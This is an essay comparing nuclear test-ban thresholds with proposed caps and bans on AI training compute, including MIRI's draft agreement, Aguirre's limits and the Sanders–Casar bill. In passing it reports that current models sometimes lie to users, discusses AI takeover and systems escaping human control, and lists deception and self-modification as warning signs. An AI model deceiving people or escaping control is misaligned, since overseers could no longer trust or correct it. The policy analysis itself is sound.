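Schelling had made a related point in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, about white residents leaving American neighborhoods as black residents moved in. Schelling (1980) argues that nobody can expect the process to stop at 10, 30 or 60 percent, because no percentage stands out, so the only stable points are at the extremes. He adds that a quota can hold a neighborhood at an intermediate figure only if people openly agree on it and someone enforces it.

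Schelling's argument is strongest where the parties cannot talk, so it applies less strongly to the treaty, which diplomats negotiated in Geneva for more than two years. He acknowledges in *Arms and Influence* that with enough time and lawyers, negotiators could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere.

Even so, the talks went much as he would have expected. No cap meant the same thing to all five powers, and in Washington alone officials considered 1 kiloton, 1.8 kilograms and 500 tons within about two years. Zero was the only figure that did not favor one laboratory's needs over another's. It still wasn't inevitable, since the powers had known about it all along and accepted it only after their attempts to set a cap had failed and become politically damaging.

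### Simple bans and complicated rules

Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) examines attempts to limit weapons from ancient times to the present and finds that complete bans have usually worked better than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. Bans on exploding bullets, blinding lasers and chemical weapons have largely held. Rules that allowed submarines and bombers to attack only some targets collapsed in wartime, as states began attacking the forbidden ones too.

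One difficulty with this comparison is that states ban the weapons they can most easily do without. Scharre and Lamberth themselves say that whether states want a limit depends most on the weapon's military value, and that most successful bans cover weapons that are not especially effective. The ban on blinding lasers may have lasted because it was simple, or because armies had other ways to disable an enemy. Bombers and submarines were too useful to give up, and a total ban on them might have collapsed just as quickly.

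They also note that several American-Soviet arms treaties worked despite their complicated rules, which they attribute to the treaties having only two parties and applying in peacetime.

### Why 150 kilotons held

The 1974 cap fits that exception well. Two governments agreed on it openly, each could monitor the other's test site with its own instruments, and the two were not at war. The cap was also high enough that they had little reason to break it. Both observed it for years before it was legally binding, which is consistent with Scharre and Lamberth's finding that legal status has made little difference to whether states keep to a limit.

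Schelling's question about why a country should stop at ten and not eleven came up in 1974, when Kissinger and Gromyko argued over 150 and 200 kilotons. But once they settled on 150, neither government tried to renegotiate it upward, and two years later they used the same number for peaceful explosions. An arbitrary figure can become a natural stopping point once everyone knows it. Schelling allows for this, since he thinks people often follow an existing rule because everyone expects everyone else to.

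He was right that limits set above zero cause arguments, as the long dispute over Soviet yields showed. But the cap survived those arguments, partly because a 200-kiloton test, whether by mistake or by cheating, would not have changed much.

A cap of a few kilograms or tons would have been much harder to maintain. Inspectors would have had to measure a nuclear yield that might be smaller than that of the chemical explosive around it. More governments would also have had to accept the cap, including dozens without nuclear weapons, for whom an exemption for small tests would have been useless. Many of them were already demanding a "non-discriminatory" treaty, meaning one without special privileges for the five nuclear-weapon states.

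The 1974 cap showed that two rivals can keep to a limit if they can measure it roughly and don't badly want to exceed it. Neither condition held for a very low cap in 1995. Governments have also kept to zero for longer. The superpowers tested under the 1974 cap for about sixteen years, whereas no country that signed the 1996 treaty has openly tested since signing it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested since 1996, but none of them had signed.

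Scharre and Lamberth add that rules for a technology that is still changing are more likely to last if they are based on what a weapon is meant to do rather than on technical details. The yield cap largely avoided this problem, because a kiloton was the same amount of energy in 1990 as in 1974.

### What counts as a nuclear explosion

The 1996 treaty bans nuclear explosions without defining one. In June 1995, India proposed a definition that would have covered any release of nuclear energy caused by squeezing nuclear material with chemical explosives. The proposed wording would have allowed peaceful explosions, and Western diplomats criticized the drafting. They preferred the short Australian text and an understanding that it meant zero yield.

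The Arms Control Association's paper *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, by its director, Daryl Kimball, explains that the main negotiating states took zero to mean no self-sustaining chain reaction. Zero could not mean no fission at all, because a few atoms in any piece of plutonium are always splitting. The treaty therefore allows "subcritical" experiments, in which the reaction dies out by itself, but bans hydronuclear experiments, in which it briefly sustains itself. Johnson quotes a British statement that sounds stricter, ruling out test explosions that release any nuclear energy, "no matter how small."

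So the treaty still has a threshold, but it is a physical one that negotiators did not have to bargain over. Scharre and Lamberth describe something similar in the treaties on land mines and cluster munitions, which sound absolute but have complications in their definitions. In the test ban's case, the complications are in an understanding outside the treaty's text.

Experiments on either side of this line may look the same from a distance. The Arms Control Association says the global monitoring network can detect any militarily significant test, which may well be true, but a hydronuclear experiment can be far too small for it to detect. The treaty allows short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, but only once it enters into force.

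### Accusations and threats to resume testing

American officials have accused both Russia and China of breaking the zero-yield standard. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia was probably not observing it. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told the disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly carried out a nuclear explosion in June 2020. China denied it. The organization that runs the monitoring network said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at the time, but this does not rule out a very small or muffled one.

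By then President Trump had announced, at the end of October 2025, that he had ordered the Pentagon to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with those of other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein 2025) pointed out that the Pentagon does not test nuclear weapons, and that the Department of Energy tests them all the time without nuclear explosions. People disagreed about whether Trump meant explosions or missile tests, and later statements by the vice president and defense secretary did not clear this up.

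In a television interview recorded the next day, Trump claimed that Russia and China were testing "but they don't talk about it." Energy Secretary Chris Wright suggested on November 2 that the president meant "non-critical" tests, which would be legal under the treaty. According to the Arms Control Association, by December the White House had neither confirmed Wright's explanation nor offered evidence for Trump's claim about Russia and China. The United States had also cast the only vote against an annual United Nations resolution supporting the ban.

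In 2026 the American government worked to improve detection and also pursued talks. On September 30 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) says the experiment imitated the kind of muffled test that China is accused of hiding.

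Washington had also been talking quietly with Beijing about China's growing arsenal and its compliance with the ban, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that by October the administration was pressing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites. Visits could make future accusations easier to check, as the American-Soviet experiment of 1988 did for the 150-kiloton cap, but they would not reveal what happened in 2020.

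Russia treats Trump's order as a threat to test. Maria Zakharova, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, said so on the treaty's thirtieth anniversary in September 2026, according to journalist Taisiya Zakharova's *Захарова выразила тревогу из-за подготовки США к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). In mid-November Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to international organizations in Vienna, repeated that Moscow would respond if the United States or anyone else resumed testing, according to *Ульянов* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT. He still described a resumption as only a possibility.

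### Which limits bind the United States and Russia now

By September 2026, 179 of the 188 countries that had signed the 1996 treaty had ratified it. But it can enter into force only when 44 named countries have all ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States and Russia. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and Trump's first administration said in 2018 that it would not seek another vote. Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Russian officials blame the United States for the delay, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026).

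| Limit | What it forbids | Position of the United States and Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 treaty | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Both are bound |
| 1974 treaty | Underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons | Both are bound |
| 1976 treaty | Single peaceful explosions above 150 kilotons | Both are bound |
| 1996 treaty | All nuclear explosions | Both have signed, but the treaty is not in force |

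The Arms Control Association argues that signing the 1996 treaty already obliges both countries not to test. Under international law, a state that has signed a treaty generally must not defeat its purpose before ratifying it. In 2016 all five nuclear powers that had signed said that any nuclear test explosion would defeat the treaty's purpose. But the duty lapses if a state makes clear that it does not intend to join, and an American lawyer could argue that the 2018 announcement made that clear. The United States has not withdrawn its signature, though. Russia's case is a little clearer, since President Putin said in November 2025 that Moscow did not plan to abandon its obligations under the treaty unless others tested.

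The 1992 act banned American tests only until another country tested, which India did in 1998, so that ban no longer applies. Russia's moratorium is voluntary, as its foreign ministry confirmed in a September 2026 statement reported in RT's *МИД* (2026).

The 1974 cap is therefore still the only treaty limit in force on the size of American and Russian underground weapons tests. Neither government has publicly given notice of withdrawal, and the treaty's latest five-year term began in December 2025, about six weeks after Trump's announcement. A 100-kiloton underground test by either country would go against the 1996 treaty, which both have signed, but would not exceed the 1974 cap.

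## What AI proposals would cap and what they would prohibit

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter known as the pause letter. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the request.

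Despite its name, this pause was a cap, because laboratories could have kept training models no more powerful than GPT-4 and selling everything they had already built. The signatories did not set a numerical limit. It could have been based on GPT-4's training compute or its test scores, but the two measures soon diverged. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, outperforms the original GPT-4 on most tests with about a fifth of the training compute.

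The words "prohibition" and "ban" are also used loosely. In October 2025 the signatories of another statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which governments could lift once scientists broadly agreed that development was safe and the public strongly supported it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary cap on less powerful systems.

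The proposals are easier to compare by what they forbid, what they leave lawful and how long they would last.

### AI has no natural zero

In the 1996 test ban, zero yield meant no self-sustaining chain reaction. AI training has no similar physical dividing line. OpenAI trained GPT-1 in 2018 with about 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, which sixteen Nvidia H100 chips could now do in about 20 minutes. Grok 4 took about 28 million times as much compute, but both models were trained by the same basic process of adjusting parameters to reduce errors.

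Nobody proposes a ban on all training, which would also stop people from making spam filters, weather models and software that analyzes medical scans. An AI ban therefore has to specify a capability, a kind of research or an amount of compute.

Banning a named capability comes closest to addressing what most supporters of a ban fear. But people can disagree about whether a system has that capability, even after testing it. On September 3, 2026, the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). AGI usually means AI that equals human ability across most mental tasks. If building AGI were a crime, a company president would be much less likely to say this.

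Some proposals define the AI systems they would ban by their consequences, covering any system that might lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that this cannot work as law, because regulators have to act before the harm occurs. It recommends setting exact thresholds based on earlier, observable steps and holding anyone who crosses them liable, regardless of intent. It cites nuclear treaties as a precedent.

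The test ban only partly supports this argument, since the 1996 treaty leaves "nuclear explosion" undefined. Governments could manage without a definition because there was a physical threshold they could all recognize.

A ban on a kind of research could cover work that needs few chips, such as inventing a better training method. Its drafters would have to distinguish that work from other computer science, which often uses the same mathematics.

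Compute is the easiest of these to measure, but any particular limit is arbitrary. Schelling's question about nuclear weapons applies here too. If 10^24 FLOP is acceptable, why not twice that? The proposals that give a number all use whole powers of ten, which suggests the figures were chosen to be easy to remember and agree on. That still leaves a choice between limits that differ by at least a factor of ten. MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence.

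### Caps on training and operation

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), by the AI policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, is an early treaty draft. Its main provision would forbid anyone to develop an AI system with more than an agreed amount of compute. Governments would also prepare emergency plans, protect whistleblowers, promise to avoid an AI arms race and negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the treaty. The draft resembles the 1974 test treaty in form, since it would allow development below a limit and ban it above, but it was meant to apply worldwide.

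In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an exception that would let a single international institution develop advanced AI while its member states stopped all other advanced AI development. Narrower AI would remain lawful for everyone. For advanced AI, this design limits who may build a system more than how large the system may be.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed two caps in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). One would forbid training runs above 10^27 FLOP. The other would limit a finished system to 10^20 operations a second, the combined full speed of about 100,000 H100 chips. At that speed, a computer would need almost four months to perform 10^27 operations.

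The limit on operation has no real counterpart in the test treaties, which did not restrict what a state did with a finished bomb. For AI, it addresses a gap in any training cap, because a developer can often get better answers from the same model by letting it compute for longer, and can run many copies at once. Systems below Aguirre's two limits would face stricter regulation as they combined more autonomy, generality and intelligence. Both limits would last until an international agreement lifted them.

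Aguirre set the training cap well above the compute used for any model known at the time. Grok 4, released a few months later, used about half the compute it allowed. By late 2026 the cap was close to constraining the largest developers, since GPT-6 Astra's training reportedly came just short of it.

### MIRI's agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, is a much more detailed draft than Aguirre's. It would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP, a thousand times lower than Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around $1 million. A 10^27 FLOP run would cost about $1 billion at the price per operation that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

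Under MIRI's proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country. Members would forbid new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and get approval in advance, and officials could monitor and pause them. Smaller runs would need no permission. MIRI chose the 10^22 threshold so that hobbyists and ordinary computer users would not cross it by accident.

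The draft would separately forbid post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training is further training meant to improve an existing model's skills or behavior. Without this rule, a company could keep improving an existing large model without starting a new one.

People could keep using older models, including those trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, and could post-train them up to the limit. A cap this low would stop developers from training replacements at a similar scale, though the coalition could create exceptions for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

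The coalition would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than the computing power of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so small companies and university groups would still have some room to work unsupervised.

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a number format that developers commonly use for training. Sixteen of them perform 1.6 × 10^16. Dividing each threshold by that speed gives the shortest time in which such a cluster could reach it:

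10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) = 625,000 seconds, or about a week

Chips rarely run at full speed during training because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply that its chips averaged about 56 percent of 10^15 operations a second. The last column below uses that rate.

| Threshold (FLOP) | What begins there | 16 H100s at full speed | 16 H100s at Grok 4's rate |
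|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Advance approval and monitoring | 7 days | 13 days |
| 10^23 | Ban on further training of an existing model | 72 days | about 4 months |
| 10^24 | Ban on new training runs | about 2 years | about 3½ years |

MIRI estimates that a training run would take 730 days to reach the last threshold. It notes that this would be longer than any run so far, and thinks officials might detect it. A developer could shorten the run by using 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but about twice as fast on these chips, so two years would be a realistic time rather than a minimum.

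The chip limit therefore supports the training cap fairly well, since an unmonitored cluster of lawful size would need years to reach the cap. It supports the monitoring threshold less well, because the same cluster could pass that threshold in a week or two. By comparison, the 100,000 chips that would match Grok 4's training run would reach 10^24 FLOP in about five hours.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, shows where the cap falls among real models. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, so the rule of thumb for training compute applies to the smaller figure. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

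6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a little more than three times MIRI's cap. DeepSeek then trained V3 further to produce R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. Scher and colleagues estimate R1's total at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If both totals are roughly right, the further training took several times 10^23 FLOP, though rounding makes the exact figure uncertain. So MIRI's agreement would have forbidden both the original run and the further training. It would also have forbidden OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

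### Why MIRI set its cap so low

MIRI does not think these models are dangerous in the way it fears, but it gives several reasons for setting the limit below them. AI companies have begun to say they cannot rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and tests of model capabilities are unreliable. The agreement would also take a year or two to come into force, and MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that estimate, a 10^24 FLOP run would by then match a run of 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP using 2025 methods, about the scale of DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120B.

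MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence while letting the world have the most capable AI that doesn't substantially increase the risk of catastrophe. It hopes that the dangerous level is well above the best existing models, but it puts the cap below them because it cannot say how far above them the danger begins. Someone worried about jobs might want a still lower cap, because even slightly better models could affect employment.

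This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it does not lead to any particular number, since the same uncertainty could support 10^23 or 10^25. MIRI says it is not attached to its figures and describes its 10^24 threshold as a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with that much compute and the methods available when the agreement begins. The draft lets the coalition change the thresholds later.

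### Where MIRI's cap becomes a ban

The draft by Scher and colleagues also forbids some research at any scale. It would prohibit work on AI algorithms that advances toward superintelligence, because better methods could make the compute cap ineffective. It would also prohibit research that might defeat the agreement's verification system. Officials would look for violations partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

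Monitored training runs would probably have to use methods from an approved list. A developer could use an algorithm that existed before the agreement, but monitors would flag a newer one as evidence of forbidden research. This would prohibit some training runs below the compute cap because of their methods.

MIRI's draft goes further than any of the test treaties. Weapons designers could study warheads with computer models and nonnuclear experiments under both the 1974 cap and the 1996 ban, and they still do. The draft would forbid some comparable AI research, so a researcher who found a more efficient training method with a few chips could break the agreement without coming near any of its compute limits.

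Scher and colleagues describe these restrictions as narrow, but they would be much harder to define than the cap. A method that lets developers train a model with less compute may be just as useful for a medical model as for a general one. The draft still needs the restrictions because a training cap alone would let developers get steadily more capability from each operation.

Under the proposed agreement, the halt would last as long as it takes to make superintelligence safe, potentially decades. It is temporary in principle, like the pause proposed in the pause letter, but would be much longer.

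### Limiting a share of a company's compute

A FLOP cap on training usually doesn't cover the many experiments that come before the final run. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a limit on the whole research effort. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would limit AI companies to using 15 percent of their compute for work that makes AI more capable. The companies would use the rest for serving customers, safety research and other purposes.

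The 15 percent would cover training, experimenting with new algorithms, and making and filtering training data. It would also cover the compute that AI models use inside the company to help with any of this. Work that improved both safety and capability would count entirely as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean acknowledge that many cases would be hard to classify. Companies would regularly publish how they had divided their compute, and independent auditors would check the figures.

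In one example, a company starts with 64 percent of its compute in capabilities research, 19 percent in serving customers and 4 percent in other research, including safety. It would have to cut the capabilities share by more than three quarters, a severe restriction for a company whose business depends on having a better model than its competitors.

But the limit is a percentage of a company's total compute, so it rises as that total grows. Once this company's compute had grown a little more than fourfold, 15 percent of it would equal the amount the company originally used for capabilities research. The plan also sets no maximum size for a training run. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could repeat the Grok 4 run in about ten weeks on the 150,000 it was allowed to use for capabilities research.

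Larsen and Dean intend the plan to be temporary. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion," in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They think that delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to arrange something more durable. MIRI's agreement is one of the two plans they mention.

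The March 2026 draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, which quotes the pause letter, would instead limit the supply of compute by stopping the construction of new AI data centers. This would slow the growth of total computing power, much as a quota on chips would, but would not by itself prevent a company from using an existing data center for a record training run.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

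The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to a true ban. It would permanently forbid anyone in the United States to build or deploy superintelligence, however little compute that took. What the act would prohibit therefore depends on how it defines superintelligence.

The bill's definition of artificial superintelligence changed in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary that Sanders and Casar published on September 3, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The bill they introduced on September 23 covered a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban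 artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) likewise describes a system that exceeds human cognitive ability.

Dropping "match" narrows the ban considerably. The earlier wording would have banned AGI as well as superintelligence, and if Brockman was right about Astra, it might have banned a product that OpenAI released on the day the summary came out. The later wording would allow a system that merely equalled people. Regulators would still have to decide how to divide human thought into domains and whether to compare the system with an average person or the best expert, and those choices could shift the threshold by years of AI progress.

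The bill's other definition of superintelligence is a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. In their earlier summary, Sanders and Casar gave overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government as an example of disempowerment, which is a much lower bar than destroying humanity. Nobody can safely test for this ability by letting a system try, so regulators would have to infer it from indirect evidence. A press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the target more loosely as machines that humans cannot control, which is a different property because a system could escape human control without being better than people at most tasks.

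According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said the bill would also ban systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics." These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for officials to watch for, which is a weaker rule than a ban.

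If the bill bans these characteristics outright, it might cover models that are already in use. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that current models sometimes lie to their users, and AI companies cannot rule out that their models could substantially help with biological and chemical weapons. A strict regulator could then restrict more under the precursor rule than under the ban on superintelligence. If the characteristics are only warning signs, their effect would depend on how officials interpret them.

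### The cap inside the bill

The bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI. According to Stan, a summary of the bill's provisions defines this as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. That is less than half the compute used to train GPT-4, so measured by compute, this pause is stricter than the one the 2023 letter requested. Casar has stressed that the bill would not stop all AI. A company could still train smaller models, including some several times larger than MIRI's agreement would allow, as long as they were not superintelligent and did not break the rule on precursors.

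The European Union uses the same number only as a reporting threshold, so a company that crosses it takes on extra duties but does not have to stop, as it would under the Sanders–Casar bill. An earlier American bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would set up a federal program to evaluate systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. It is closer to the European law, though its threshold is ten times as high.

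The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before developing a system and, as Roll Call reports, get final approval before releasing it to the public. This licensing system would replace the temporary cap, but the ban on superintelligence would remain.

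People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty." The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built. But officials might confirm that a system was superintelligent too late to contain it. MIRI's compute cap is meant to avoid this problem. The pause and the rule on precursors are the parts of the bill that could stop a developer earlier.

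### The designs on one scale

The table lists proposals in order, from those that limit only the scale of AI development to those that forbid a capability outright. The order does not reflect how long each limit would last. For example, the pause letter's cap was much lower than Aguirre's, but its signatories asked for only six months. The position of Miotti and Wasil's treaty is approximate because it could be strict or loose depending on the limit governments chose. The Sanders–Casar bill appears twice because its pause and its ban work differently.

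| Design | What it forbids | What stays lawful | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen and Dean, 2026 | Spending more than 15 percent of a company's compute on capabilities research | Training runs of any size within that share | From January 2027 until a more durable policy replaces it |
| Aguirre, 2025 | Training above 10^27 FLOP and operation above 10^20 operations a second | Smaller and slower systems, under regulation | Until an international agreement lifts it |
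| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | Training above an agreed amount of compute | Training below that amount | As long as the treaty lasts |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Training weaker systems and using existing ones | At least six months |
| Sanders–Casar bill, pause | Developing systems trained with 10^25 or more operations | Smaller systems that do not break the bill's other rules | Until a new department is staffed and has set rules |
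| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | New training above 10^24 FLOP, further training above 10^23, and some research at any scale | Existing models, small runs, and monitored runs between 10^22 and 10^24 | Potentially decades |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | All other AI | Until there is broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support |
| Sanders–Casar bill, ban | Building or deploying superintelligence | Other AI, subject to the rule on precursors and to licensing | Permanently |

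## How AI progress would continue beneath a compute cap

A cap on training compute would limit the size of training runs, but developers would keep learning to get more from runs under the cap. Finke (2026) writes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap like MIRI's "will not pause AI development," even if governments set it below the compute that developers commonly use. Better training data and algorithms would still lead to more capable models.

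*From AGI to ASI* (2026) attributes the recent growth of AI to three trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, developers spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls to about a third. Together these make about an elevenfold gain each year. A cap at the size of today's largest runs would remove the growth from chips and spending but leave the threefold gain in efficiency. By this rough estimate, progress would continue at a little under half its former pace, measured in orders of magnitude.

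MIRI's cap is about a thousandth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, so new models would start well behind the best existing ones and improve from there.

### The arithmetic of a fixed cap

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. Despite its name, algorithmic efficiency usually includes gains from better data. If efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, then for a developer who trains right at the cap:

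effective compute after t years = cap × g^t

Suppose that g is 3 and the cap is 10^24 FLOP. After three years:

10^24 × 3^3 = 2.7 × 10^25

A lawful run in the third year would then produce a model as capable as one that would have needed 27 times the cap when the agreement began. To hold effective compute constant, governments would have to divide the cap by three every year:

10^24 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^22

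After a little over four years, the ban on training would have to start at about 10^22 FLOP, the level above which MIRI's draft now requires only approval.

The figure of 3, which MIRI also uses, comes from a 2024 statistical study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), Ho raised the best guess to a tenfold gain each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The last column of this table shows how long it would be before a 10^24 FLOP training run could match a 10^27 FLOP run that used the starting year's methods. GPT-6 Astra's training run was roughly 10^27 FLOP.

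| Yearly gain (g) | What a 10^24 run would match after three years | Cap needed after three years to cancel the gain | Time to match a 10^27 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (low end of Ho's range) | 8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 10 years |
| 3 (2024 study) | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 6.3 years |
| 10 (Ho's best guess) | 10^27 | 10^21 | 3 years |
| 50 (high end of Ho's range) | 1.3 × 10^29 | 8 × 10^18 | 1.8 years |

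The same cap might keep new models below the late-2026 frontier for a decade or for less than two years. In the worst case, the cap would have to fall below the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-1 in 2018.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Other estimates vary just as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2- to 6-fold a year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates 6-fold with its main method and about 20-fold with another. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach each of several test scores. Its weighted average is a 60-fold gain a year, so the compute needed for a given score halves every two months.

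Developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, so researchers have few models to compare. Some laboratories also have better methods than others, and if a statistical model doesn't account for this, differences between companies can appear as progress over time. Ho mentions a critic's argument that, for this reason, progress could be up to nine times slower than one of Ho's papers found. Developers also train models to do well on popular tests, which can make progress look faster than it is.

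Ho offers a simpler check. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Working backward from the scores of other GPT models, Ho estimates a gain of two to five times a year. This is only one pair of models on one test, but it is close to what a cap would permit, since results improved with about the same training compute.

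### How much compute researchers need to find better methods

A cap could also make better methods harder to discover, because researchers need compute to test them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute past discoveries needed. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, all of them for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total operations in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware.

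Limiting researchers to either eight H100 chips or the compute OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of these 36 innovations. Nine of them needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and their inventors only had to run short tests.

Barnett's limits are stricter than the caps in most AI proposals. They restrict everything a researcher computes in a given period, or all the chips a researcher owns, whereas a cap on training runs would allow any number of smaller experiments. The table compares some of Barnett's examples with the 16 H100s that MIRI's agreement would allow outside a monitored facility.

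| Innovation | What it does | Operations in the original experiments | Time on 16 H100s at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, 2016 | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 9 minutes |
| Transformer, 2017 | Provides the basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10^19 | 42 minutes |
| AdamW, 2018 | Adjusts parameters during training | 1.8 × 10^19 | 18 minutes |
| RMSNorm, 2019 | Keeps the numbers inside a model stable | 1.4 × 10^20 | 2.4 hours |
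| ZeRO, 2020 | Divides a model's training among many chips | Negligible | Too few chips, since the tests used the equivalent of about 50 |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | Speeds up one of the Transformer's main calculations | 6.2 × 10^20 | 11 hours |

Discovery takes more compute than these figures suggest. Papers usually report the experiments that worked, and other researchers may later use much more compute to check whether a method still helps in a large model. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Barnett's list also leaves out methods that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret.

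The compute used to develop each innovation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and caps at those levels might start to slow research. But researchers may be using more compute simply because they have it. Barnett expects them to run smaller experiments under a cap and stop unpromising ones sooner, and concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

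### Whether better methods help small runs as much as large ones

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) gives evidence that a cap would slow progress more than these calculations suggest. The researchers trained small language models, with up to 29 million parameters, and removed modern improvements one at a time to see how much compute each had saved.

In runs of about 10^15 FLOP, all the improvements they tested together made training only about 8 times more compute-efficient than with the LSTM, the leading design before the Transformer. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they could not test raised the total gain to about 76-fold. The 2024 study led by Ho had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

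Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the difference by the size of the training runs. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. When they extend this trend to the larger runs of 2023 and include the gain from a better rule for balancing model size against data, they get a total reduction in compute of about 3,400-fold. At 10^16 FLOP, the reduction might be only 20-fold.

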